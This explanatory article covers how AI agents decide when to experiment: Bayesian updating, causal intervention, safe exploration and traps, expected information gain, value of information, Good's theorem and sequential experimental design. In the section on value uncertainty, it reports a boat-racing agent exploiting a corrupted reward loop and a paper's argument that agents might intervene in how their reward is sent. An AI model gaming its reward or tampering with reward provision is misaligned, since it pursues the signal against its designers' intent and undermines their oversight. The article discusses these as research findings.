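# How AI agents experiment to resolve uncertainty about the world and about values, and when they should hold back

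## Acting in order to learn

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a delivery robot, a trading program, or a person. Agents usually have to choose before they know everything relevant. They may not know how their surroundings will respond, or exactly what they should be trying to achieve. An agent can then act on its best guess, wait for more information, or do something in order to find out. An experiment, here, is any action chosen at least partly for what the result will reveal. A chemist running an assay is experimenting, and so is a robot that pushes a door to see whether it opens.

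Experiments use up time and materials, and some cause irreversible damage or harm people who had no say in them. Whether to run one therefore depends on what the agent could learn, what it could damage, and whether it could learn the same thing with less time, material, or risk.

### Agents, environments and hypotheses

The usual formal set-up comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that bring high reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a very general version in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy gives the probability of each next action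 for every possible history. Similarly, an environment gives the probability of each next observation and reward for every history and action. These definitions don't require the environment to reset after a failure, so the agent may get only one run.

The reward function is the rule that scores outcomes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter have the agent receive the reward from outside, along with the observation, while Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, has the agent compute it by comparing its own state with its goal. In both cases, the agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, often with less weight on later rewards.

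If the agent knew its environment, it could calculate that policy, though the calculation might be very large. If it does not, it can assign probabilities to hypotheses, each a complete description of how the environment might behave. The probabilities before an observation are the prior, and those after it are the posterior. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) treats the environment as a draw from the prior and has the agent update its probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step. The agent multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

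Suppose there are two buttons, one that pays out with probability 2/3 and one that pays out with probability 1/3. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it gives "left is better" and "right is better" a prior of 1/2 each. It presses left and gets a payout. Multiplying each prior by the probability of that payout gives 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for "left is better" and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for "right is better", which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. A second payout from the left button would raise "left is better" to 4/5, while a blank would return it to 1/2. Before the first press, the agent could predict how far its beliefs would move but not in which direction, since a payout and a blank were equally likely and would have shifted them by equal amounts. Being able to predict the size of the shift makes it possible to put a value on an experiment before running it.

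The same rule applies when there are more hypotheses, though the bookkeeping is different. In *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (Loxley, 2025), the agent counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, adds a small constant to every count, and divides by the new total. Suppose an action can lead to state A or state B, and has led to A three times and never to B. If the constant is 1, the estimated probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5. The constant represents the prior and keeps the estimate for an unseen outcome above zero.

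### Unsure about the world, unsure about values

In the button example, a payout was assumed to be good, and the agent was unsure only about how the world worked. A robot told to clear out a garage may face both kinds of uncertainty. It may not know whether a shelf will bear its weight, which it can find out with a careful push. It may also not know whether the owner wants to keep a box of old letters. The robot could throw the box away and watch what happened to it without learning whether the owner wanted the letters. Uncertainty about what counts as good extends to moral questions, where an agent could know every consequence of two actions and still not know which was better.

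Reinforcement learning usually handles uncertainty about values through the reward signal. If the reward is by definition the measure of success, the agent only has to learn which actions make it high, and that is a question about the world. This approach works only to the extent that the signal measures what the designers want. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) distinguishes the true reward from the observed reward, which is a possibly corrupted version of it. In a boat-racing game, the true reward might depend on the agent's final position or finishing time, as the designers intended, but the agent found a loop on which the observed reward was higher than the true one. An agent that assumes the signal is correct has no reason to leave the loop, even if all its beliefs about how the boat moves are true.

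More data of the same kind may not resolve an agent's uncertainty. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that receives a large reward because something about the world satisfies its designers. The agent might conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and the paper points out that no observation can refute this. If both explanations give every reward so far the same probability, updating on those rewards leaves the explanations' relative probabilities as they were in the agent's prior. To get any further, the agent needs either another source of evidence about what people want or an assumption about how the rewards come to be sent.

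### Watching, asking, simulating and intervening

An agent can learn by watching its environment without intervening. This shows which things occur together and how often, and it does little harm beyond the delay, although delay can be harmful when something is already going wrong. However, the agent can observe only the situations that happen to arise.

By asking, an agent can learn things it could not find out with its own sensors, above all what somebody prefers. It can also learn about dangers. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that asks a mentor for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar. The mentor is a person or system able to show it what to do, so the agent can avoid a bad action without having to try it first. Asking takes up the mentor's time, and the mentor may be wrong.

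Simulating means running a model in place of the environment, whether in software or by reasoning. A simulated crash hurts nobody, and the agent can repeat it many times. The agent can also learn something new from the results, just as a chess program can find strong moves from the rules alone. But a simulation can only reveal the consequences of what its model includes. If the model leaves out the rot in the garage shelf, simulated pushes won't show that the rot could make the shelf collapse, however many the agent runs.

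The remaining option is to intervene, which means changing something in the environment and observing what happens. An intervention can reveal facts that nobody knew or had built into a model, but it can also damage whatever it affects. Asking questions and running simulations also count as experiments when the agent chooses them for the information they provide. They are much safer than interventions, and sometimes they are enough. But observation alone can't distinguish between some hypotheses, and there may be no one to ask.

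### When watching cannot separate the hypotheses

An agent in a pumping station notices that a valve and a warning lamp are correlated. The valve is open and the lamp lit 45% of the time, the valve is closed and the lamp dark 45% of the time, and each kind of mismatch occurs 5% of the time. The valve may control the lamp, or the lamp's circuit may control the valve. Every observation is equally probable under both hypotheses, so if the agent starts by giving each a 50% probability, it will still do so after a million observations.

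Now the agent opens the valve by hand. If the valve controls the lamp, the lamp lights with probability 0.9. If the lamp controls the valve, opening the valve by hand doesn't affect the lamp, which is lit with probability 0.5 as before. Seeing the lamp lit once raises the probability that the valve controls the lamp from 0.5 to 0.64. Seeing it lit in each of five separate trials raises the odds to about 19 to 1. The pressure in the pipe might instead control both. Opening the valve can't distinguish this from the lamp controlling the valve, because the lamp would be lit half the time in either case. To tell these two apart, the agent has to switch the lamp and look at the valve.

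*Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) gives the simplest version of the same pair. "v1 causes v2" and "v2 causes v1" look the same to an observer, but can be told apart by intervening. The general point is due to Judea Pearl, whose *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) distinguishes the probability of y when one sees x, written P(y | x), from the probability of y when one brings x about, written P(y | do(x)). Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise, and holds that answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one. For example, sales records alone cannot show what will happen if a shop doubles its price, because customers may not react as they did to earlier price rises. *Generalizing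 Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts learning from labelled examples on the level of seeing, and "bandit" problems, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, on the level of doing.

Passive data can still answer some causal questions. If an agent assumes that one measured variable z influences both x and y, and that nothing else does, Pearl's methods give the effect of x on y without any intervention. The agent averages P(y | x, z) over the values of z, weighting each by P(z). *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) also notes that observation can sometimes distinguish otherwise equivalent causal diagrams if one assumes a particular form for the errors or the relationships. In these cases the agent relies on an assumption instead of an experiment, so it needs grounds for that assumption. Pearl observes that in the example with z, the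 assumptions have no testable implications in the data.

The same difficulty arises with trained neural networks. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 coloured three-digit images in which each digit's hue tracked its size. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but they could have done this by reading either shape or hue. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagreed with shape-based ones. The researchers then chose edits for which the remaining hypotheses about a network made different predictions, and discarded the hypotheses that the results contradicted. An average of 13.6 edits per image was enough to establish how the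 network would respond to every edit within a set limit. This guarantee requires one of the hypotheses to be true. When a network bypassed a component that every hypothesis relied on, the guarantee could fail undetected, and twenty extra interventions chosen at random refuted 69% of the affected guarantees.

### Exploration, exploitation and caution

Editing a picture harms nothing. Most agents pay for their experiments, if only in the reward they could have earned by doing something else. Suppose an agent knows that an old button pays half the time, and that a new one pays either 80% or 10% of the time with equal probability. The new button's average is 45%, so if there is one press left the agent should use the old one. With a thousand presses left it should try the new one. The first try costs 0.05 of a payout on average, and there is an even chance that the new button is worth an extra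 0.3 on every press from then on. To exploit is to take the action that looks best on present beliefs, to explore is to take another for the sake of what it may reveal, and the exploration-exploitation problem is how to divide one's actions between them. (The earlier pair of buttons hid the problem, because there a press on either was equally informative about both.)

In principle, a Bayesian agent does not need a separate rule for when to act in order to learn. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the agent can plan over both its own future beliefs and the states of the environment, and that a policy that maximises expected reward in this way is Bayes-optimal. The calculation is usually too large to carry out, so most practical methods approximate it.

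With the buttons, the agent risks only forgone reward, and it can return to the old button at any time. The further problem of caution concerns harm that nobody can repair. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, and they argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes that such cases do not arise. In their minimal example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. Trying one of them is a perfectly informative experiment but a useless one, because the agent then has no decision left to apply the answer to.

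A trap is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the good outcomes it could reach before. *TW-CRL* (2025) defines traps more strictly for tasks with a definite goal, requiring that every action from a trap state lead to another trap state and that no goal state be a trap. A robot that has to push an object to a target enters a trap state if it knocks the object off the table. Environments often don't penalize such states, so the agent may get no signal when it makes the mistake. Traps can also end learning. Loxley describes a maze of 25 squares, three of which the agent can never leave. An agent that sets out to explore every square will eventually get stuck on one of those three, most likely before it has seen the whole maze.

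An ergodic environment is one in which every state can be reached again from every other. It has no traps, and as Cohen, Catt and Hutter put it, an agent can recover from every mistake. They add that much of reinforcement learning is confined to such environments. An agent does not strictly need full ergodicity, however. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) calls an environment recoverable if the agent can get back to high reward from any state, even when it cannot return to an earlier state. For example, a robot that breaks a cup beyond repair may be able to buy another.

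"Ergodic" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic when the average over one agent's long life equals the average over many agents at a single moment. These averages can differ even where there is no trap in the ordinary sense. For example, in a repeated bet on a fair coin, heads might add 50% to a player's wealth and tails remove 40%. Average wealth across many players then grows by 5% a round, while the typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round.

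Their other example does contain a trap. A delivery robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one for each time step. A direct route through a crowd takes 10 steps and carries a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20. For a single trip, the direct route has the higher expected score, about 89 points against 80. But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, so over 23 or more trips the safe route has the higher expected total. This calculation assumes that the robot knows the risk is 1%. If it had to learn the risk by walking through the crowd, it would take a hundred trips on average to observe one case, and the robot would be destroyed in the process.

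## What an experiment is worth before it is run

To turn down an experiment like the delivery robot's walk through the crowd, an agent has to judge it without knowing the result. The agent does know how probable each result is given its current beliefs, and what it would believe and do after each one. From these it can calculate how much it expects to learn and how much it expects its choices to improve. An agent can expect to learn a lot from an experiment that won't improve its choices at all.

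Suppose an agent can carry out a new procedure that is worth 10 if it is safe and −100 if it is not. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent starts with a probability of 0.8 that the procedure is safe. A test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the procedure is safe or not. Before running the test, the agent can calculate that the procedure will pass with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. By Bayes' rule, a pass would raise the probability that it is safe from 0.8 to about 0.97, and a fail would lower it to about 0.31.

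### Expected information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities leaves the agent. For hypotheses θ with probabilities p(θ), the entropy in bits is

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a certainty has 0, and the agent's 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.72 bits. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's work on information to score experiments by how much they can be expected to reduce this uncertainty. In the notation of Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, ξ is the design of the experiment and y its result, and the expected information gain is

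EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − average over y of H(θ | y, ξ).

In the example, a pass would leave the agent with 0.18 bits of uncertainty, and a fail would leave it with 0.89, more than the 0.72 it started with. Weighted by the probabilities of a pass (0.74) and a fail (0.26), these average 0.36 bits. The expected gain is therefore 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits. Although a single result can make the agent less certain, the average uncertainty over all possible results can't be higher than the uncertainty before the experiment.

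The same quantity has a second form,

EIG(ξ) = average over θ and y of [log₂ p(y | θ, ξ) − log₂ p(y | ξ)],

which is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the result. Mutual information is symmetric, so the result tells the agent exactly as much about the hypothesis as the hypothesis would tell it about the result. The test result has an entropy of 0.83 bits beforehand. If the agent knew whether the procedure was safe, 0.47 bits would remain, because the test makes random errors. The difference is again 0.36. This form makes it clear why an unpredictable result is not enough. A coin toss has a full bit of entropy, but knowing whether the procedure is safe does nothing to predict it, so the toss yields no information about safety.

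Tsilifis, Ghanem and Hajali (2015), in *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound*, instead measure how far each result would move the agent's beliefs. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log₂(posterior/prior) under the posterior. A fail is then more informative than a pass, at 0.82 bits against 0.20, even though it leaves the agent less certain. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is still 0.36 bits.

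To compute what an experiment is worth in advance, the agent needs a prior and a model of how probable each result is under each hypothesis. The arithmetic takes a few lines with two hypotheses and two results, but it is a hard computing problem for realistic models. Rainforth and colleagues also point out that the method works only as well as the model matches the process that produces the data.

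### Value of information

Without the test, carrying out the procedure has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the agent does nothing and gets 0. With the test, the agent still does nothing after a fail, but after a pass it carries out the procedure, which then has an expected utility of about 7.03. Since the agent gives a pass a 74% probability, its expected utility with the test is 0.74 × 7.03 ≈ 5.2.

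The value of information is the difference between the two:

VOI = average over y of [max over a of E(U | a, y)] − max over a of E(U | a),

where a is an available act and U is utility. Here it is 5.2 − 0 = 5.2. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated this quantity as the value of sampling information in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the idea back to David Blackwell's earlier comparison of experiments by how much they reduce expected loss, and forward to Howard, who developed the theory further.

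If an unsafe procedure loses 1 instead of 100, the test still yields 0.36 bits, as it does for every loss in the table, because the loss affects neither the prior nor the test's accuracy. But the agent would now go ahead without the test, with an expected utility of 7.8. It would also go ahead after a fail, because 0.31 × 10 − 0.69 × 1 is still well above 0. No result would change its decision, so the test is worth nothing.

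| Loss if unsafe | Best choice without the test | Expected utility without it | Expected utility with it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go ahead | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 20 | Go ahead | 4.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 40 | Either | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 100 | Do nothing | 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 400 | Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test is worth most at a loss of 40, where the agent has no preference between its two acts. At a loss of 400 the stakes are higher, but the test is again worthless, because even a pass leaves too much risk for the agent to go ahead.

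According to *Revelation Control* (2026), further information has positive value exactly when every policy that ignores it does worse than the best policy that uses it. Whether this holds depends on the information's accuracy as well as its subject. At a loss of 1, a perfect test would be worth 0.2, because it would save the agent from going ahead in the 20% of cases where the procedure is unsafe. At a loss of 100, a perfect test would be worth 8. No experiment that bears only on whether the procedure is safe can be worth more than the perfect test, so an agent can reject any such experiment that costs more than that value without working out its accuracy.

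### Choosing by bits or by value

An obvious remedy is to count only the bits that matter to the decision. Rainforth and colleagues note that θ can be almost any quantity of interest, such as the point at which a function reaches its maximum, and need not be a parameter of the model. An agent could therefore ask how much it would learn from each experiment about which act is best.

This helps, but *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that it is not enough. In its example, an agent must state the values of two independent bits, and the best decision is to state both correctly. One bit is a fair coin, and a mistake about it means a loss of 0.01. The other is 1 with probability 0.1, and a mistake about it means a loss of 1. The agent can look up one of them first. Looking up the coin gives 1 bit of information and reduces the expected loss by 0.005. Looking up the biased bit gives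 only 0.47 bits of information but reduces the expected loss by 0.1, which is twenty times as much. An agent that maximizes information about the best decision will look up the coin. As the loss from a mistake about the coin shrinks toward zero, this choice becomes arbitrarily poor compared with the best one.

The two measures coincide when the agent's only decision is to state a probability for each hypothesis and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. The agent then does best by stating its real beliefs. In the example, its expected score is −0.72 before the test and −0.36 after it, so the value of the test is 0.36. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) presents expected information gain in this way, as the value of an experiment under the logarithmic scoring rule. Stating probabilities for this payoff is one decision problem, so an experiment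 worth at least as much as another in every decision problem must also yield at least as many bits. The converse is false, as the coin and the biased bit illustrate.

Lindley said his measure was for problems where the aim is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions. Such a measure is useful because a laboratory may not know which decisions its data will serve, and an agent that is unsure what counts as good may have no utilities from which to calculate the value of information. Tsilifis and colleagues used expected information gain to choose the best five places to measure pollutants at a contaminated site. Earlier studies had found that the best places depended on the decision as well as on the uncertainty about the ground, and they wanted to isolate the part due to uncertainty. But when the decision is known and the stakes are unequal, the agent should use the value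 of information. The earlier choice between two irreversible actions is the limiting case, since trying one yields a full bit of information that has no value for the decision.

### When the test itself does harm

Suppose the test costs 1 to run and does 20 of damage when the procedure is unsafe. A trial on a small part of a machine might do this, because whatever makes the procedure dangerous also makes the trial dangerous. Assume that the damage simply adds to whatever happens afterwards. The expected damage is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the net worth of the test is

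5.2 − 1 − 4 = 0.2.

If the damage is 25, the test's net value is 5.2 − 1 − 5 = −0.8, so the agent should do nothing and remain uncertain. The test breaks even at a damage of 21. It yields 0.36 bits however large the damage, so an agent that counted only information would always run it.

The net worth of 0.2 is a small difference between two much larger amounts. When the procedure is safe, testing gives the agent an average net gain of 8. When the procedure is unsafe, the agent loses 31 on average: 21 if the test gives a correct warning, and 121 if it does not and the agent goes ahead. Without the test, it would lose nothing. Whether testing is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the prior. If the probability that the procedure is unsafe were 0.25 instead of 0.2, the net worth would fall from 0.2 to −1.75. The agent has to estimate the danger of the experiment using the same uncertain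 belief that the experiment is supposed to improve.

The agent may also be able to choose how harsh a test to run. Suppose a gentler trial does 10 of damage instead of 20 when the procedure is unsafe, and costs 1 as before. If it is right 85% of the time, its value before costs is 3.8 and its net worth is 0.8. This is better than the rougher test, because halving the damage more than makes up for losing five points of accuracy. If it is right only 80% of the time, its value before costs is 2.4 and its net worth is −0.6, so halving the damage does not make up for losing ten points.

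### Good's theorem

Every negative figure so far has come from costs and damage. The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that when an experiment has neither, an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by experimenting before it chooses than by choosing at once. It expects to do better unless a single act would be best whatever the result.

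Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse can have one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything known about the race, and both can be correct relative to their evidence. Ayer asked why one should bet according to the second. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts Good's answer that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility as acting on less. Good extended this to evidence one already has by treating a look at one's records as a free observation.

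The proof needs only a way of dividing up expected utility. For each act a and result y, let

g(a, y) = Σ over θ of p(θ) p(y | θ) U(a, θ).

This is the part of the act's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is y. In the safe-procedure example, with a loss of 100, the parts are as follows.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 5.2 | −17.2 | −12 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

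An agent that chooses without the test has to pick one row, and its expected utility is that row's total. The highest row total, max_a Σ_y g(a, y), is 0. An agent that runs the test first can pick the best entry in each column, which by Bayes' rule belongs to the act with the highest expected utility after that result. This agent's expected utility is the sum of those best entries, Σ_y max_a g(a, y), which is 5.2 + 0 = 5.2.

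Now take any row. In every column, the best entry is at least as large as the entry in that row. Adding up the columns, the sum of the best entries is at least as large as the row's total. Since this holds for every row, it holds for the best one, so

Σ over y of max over a of g(a, y) ≥ max over a of Σ over y of g(a, y),

which is the theorem. The two sides are equal only if one row has a best entry in every column, and then the agent could have chosen that act without looking. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to taxation: a government that picks the best regime for each State separately can't do worse overall than one that applies a single regime to the whole country. *FairBED* (2026) gives the same argument in one line for an agent that minimizes expected loss.

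Frank Ramsey had found a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in a note published only decades later. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990) treats how well an agent can expect to do as a function of the probability p it gives to some proposition. For the procedure, this function is 0 until p reaches 10/11, where going ahead breaks even, and then rises in a straight line to 10 at p = 1. A test moves the agent's probability from 0.8 to either 0.31 or 0.97, which average 0.8 when weighted by how likely each result is. Because the curve never bends downwards, the weighted average of its heights at those two points can't be below its height at 0.8.

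This formulation also covers results that are hard to state. A robot may glimpse something in bad light and come away more confident that the object is red, without having learned any definite fact. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds as long as the agent trusts the coming change in its beliefs. This means that its present probability for any claim, given that it will end up with certain new probabilities, equals the new probability of that claim. Its present belief is then the average of its possible later beliefs, and the theorem follows from Ramsey's curve. Skyrms applies this even to an agent that receives no outside evidence and only thinks the matter over.

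Good's theorem concerns averages, so it does not guarantee that any particular agent will be better off for having looked. The test wrongly passes an unsafe procedure 2% of the time, and the agent then goes ahead and loses 100. Without the test, it would have done nothing. Someone who cared only about the worst case would have reason to refuse even a free test.

The agent also calculates these averages from its own beliefs. If it believes the test is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%, it will go ahead after every pass, and its real expected utility will be 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = −3.2. It would have done better without the test, although it calculated that the test was worth 5.2. The theorem still holds for expected utility calculated from the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will help when the model behind those beliefs is wrong.

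### When free information can hurt

Good took for granted that the experiment uses no money, time or other resources, that it does not change the states or payoffs the agent is trying to learn about, and that nobody else reacts to it. He also assumed that the agent is certain to update by Bayes' rule and then maximize expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds the technical condition that the prior must be a proper probability distribution.

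Skyrms illustrates an experiment's side effects with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment. When asked if he is sure it is dry, Costello says he lit it a little while ago to check. The test was completely reliable, but it used up the match. A side effect can also come from the knowledge itself. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. A free plot summary would spoil the novel by revealing the villain. The reader would then choose the biography and enjoy it less than the unspoiled novel.

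Even a free observation can leave an agent worse off if other people react to it. Suppose an agent owns a sealed crate that is equally likely to be full or empty. A full crate is worth 100 to the agent and 120 to a buyer, and an empty one is worth nothing to either. While neither knows what is inside, the buyer will pay up to 60, so the agent can sell the crate for 60. Now suppose the buyer sees the agent look inside but can't see the contents. The agent would then sell a full crate only for 100 or more, but would sell an empty one at any price. At 100 or more, the buyer would be paying for a crate worth 60 on average, and at any lower price the crate would always be empty. The buyer therefore offers nothing, and the agent keeps a crate worth 50 to it on average, which is 10 less than it could have sold it for before looking. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*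 treats competitors as part of the environment and notes that they may change their behaviour because of an experiment on some other part of it. The agent therefore has to include their responses when it calculates what an experiment is worth.

The remaining assumptions concern the agent itself. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him update as if the experiment had shown the opposite result. With the safe-procedure test, such an agent would do nothing after a pass and go ahead after a fail, for an expected utility of −17.2, so it should refuse the test. An agent that expects to misread or forget its results is a milder case. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, points out that the theorem covers only agents certain to maximize expected utility, and so may not cover an agent that is unsure which principles of choice are right. Whether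 the theorem applies to moral questions is therefore open.

Ahmed and Salow find a subtler exception in an agent that updates correctly but cannot tell exactly what it has learned. In their example, a clock without markings has a single hand that may point in any of 60 directions. A glance rules out every position except the true one and its two neighbours. The agent can buy a bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the position is an odd number, or a similar bet on even. Before it looks, odd and even are equally likely, so neither bet is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the agent buys the bet on even and loses. The same happens at every position, so the glance is certain to cost the agent 60 cents.

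Ahmed and Salow argue that a glance this imprecise need not reveal which three positions remain, so the agent may be unable to infer that the hand is on the middle one. Good's proof requires the possible pieces of evidence to divide up the cases without overlapping, and here they overlap. The example also depends on how the agent spreads its probability. If it gave 0.8 to the middle position and 0.1 to each neighbour, it would buy the winning bet. The practical danger for someone designing an agent is that it will treat a sensor's possible errors as equally likely when they are not.

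Some exceptions arise only under particular theories of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is just as reliable for agents with this option. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good an outcome it is evidence for. Skyrms argues that an agent following this theory would refuse to look, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, so deciding to look would be evidence that the opaque box was empty.

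According to Schwarz, Skyrms held that Good's proof could be repaired within causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it would bring about. Schwarz replies with a case in which a predictor has guessed whether the agent will look out of the window to see if it is raining. If she predicted that the agent would look, she put $1 in a black box and nothing in a white one. Otherwise she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average by its present beliefs. If it looks, it learns that it is the kind of agent that looks, becomes confident that she predicted this, and takes the black box, which is worth only 50 cents on average by its present beliefs. The agent therefore prefers not to look, even though the weather has nothing to do with the boxes.

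## Choosing a sequence of experiments

An agent that can run several experiments can use each result to choose the next one. In the earlier example, a single test was worthless when an unsafe procedure would lose 400, because the agent would do nothing even after a pass. Now suppose it can run the test twice, with independent errors. The probability that the procedure is safe and passes both times is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648, and the probability that it is unsafe and passes both times is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002. Going ahead only after two passes therefore has an expected utility of 0.648 × 10 − 0.002 × 400 = 5.68.

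An agent that values one test at a time would put the value of the first test at 0 and not run it. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) calls this way of choosing greedy or myopic, because the agent picks the best next experiment without considering the ones after it. In batch design, the agent fixes all its experiments before it runs any. If each test costs 1, a batch of two has a net value of 3.68. The agent can do better by stopping if the first test fails, since a second test couldn't then change its decision. It would run 1.74 tests on average, for a net value of 3.94.

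*Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) treats batch and greedy design as restricted versions of a more general problem and shows that both are usually suboptimal. The solution to the general problem is a policy that gives the next experiment for every possible history of designs and results.

### The design loop

Most adaptive design has been greedy, meaning that it chooses each experiment without planning for later ones. Rainforth and colleagues describe it as a loop. For each experiment it could run, the agent draws hypotheses from its current beliefs, uses its model to simulate results, and estimates the expected information gain. It then runs the experiment with the highest estimate, updates its beliefs on the real result, and repeats the process.

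Active learning applies this loop to training a machine-learning model when labels are expensive. The agent has a pool of unlabelled examples, such as medical scans, and in each experiment it asks an expert to label one. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Both give the first scan a 50% chance of showing disease, but one gives the second scan a 95% chance and the other gives it 5%. The agent's overall prediction is 50% for each scan, but labelling the first would yield no information about the hypotheses, while labelling the second would yield 0.71 bits. A method called Bayesian active learning by disagreement would therefore choose the second scan. Rainforth and colleagues point out that this method may still pursue the wrong goal, because it seeks information about the model's parameters, while users usually care about its predictions.

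Scoring the candidates takes the most computation. For each simulated result y, the agent needs log p(y | θ, ξ) − log p(y | ξ). It can compute the first term directly from the model, but the second depends on the probability of y averaged over all the hypotheses, which it usually has to estimate from another sample. With N simulated results and M hypotheses in each inner average, the agent has to evaluate the model about N × M times. The mean squared error shrinks as a/N + b/M², where a and b are constants. To halve the typical error, the agent must quadruple N and double M, which takes eight times as much computation, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

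One way around this is to learn an approximation to p(y | ξ) from simulated results and reuse it, so that the amounts of computation in the two stages add instead of multiplying. Any error in this approximation makes the score too high. Approximating the posterior instead gives a score that is never above the true gain. This lower bound is safer to maximize, because a bad approximation can only lower the score.

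Another lower bound compares the hypothesis that generated the simulated data with L decoys drawn from the prior. The score is the average of log(r), where r is p(y | true hypothesis) divided by the mean probability of y across all L + 1 hypotheses. That mean includes the true hypothesis, so r can't exceed L + 1 and the score can't exceed log(L + 1). Measuring a large information gain this way therefore takes many decoys.

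### Training a policy in advance

Even if it can score designs quickly, the agent has to update its beliefs and search for a design between experiments. In *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016), Huan and Marzouk instead learned a policy that took the current posterior and returned the next design. Deep Adaptive Design, which Adam Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, doesn't even need to calculate the posterior during the experiment. It simulates many complete sequences of experiments beforehand and uses them to train a neural network to choose designs that raise a lower bound on the total information gain. During the experiment, the network takes the previous designs and results and returns the next design almost immediately.

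The time saved can be large. In *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026) trained a policy to choose the voltages for an electric motor while estimating its properties. Each choice took 24 microseconds, compared with 7.4 milliseconds for a method that calculated each design during the experiment.

A policy trained for every possible history may be poor for the one that occurs. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) therefore paused partway through the experiment, updated the beliefs on the real results, and retrained the network for the remaining steps. In one test, simulated people answered 20 questions about whether they would prefer some money now or $100 after a delay. The aim was to learn how strongly each person discounted later rewards. The table gives lower-bound estimates of the total information gain in nats (1 nat is about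 1.44 bits).

| Method | Information gain |
|---|---|
| Fixed questionnaire from psychology | 1.86 |
| Random questions | 2.25 |
| Optimized fixed questions | 2.52 |
| Greedy adaptive questions | 4.45 |
| Deep Adaptive Design | 4.78 |
| Step-DAD, retrained after 10 answers | 6.71 |

Adapting to the answers made a large difference even without planning ahead. Deep Adaptive Design gained only 0.33 nats over the greedy method, and some of that gain may come from the different approximations the two methods use rather than from planning. Step-DAD's retraining gained a further 1.93 nats, but its estimate comes from 16 simulated histories, compared with 2,048 for Deep Adaptive Design, and it needed extra computation during the experiment.

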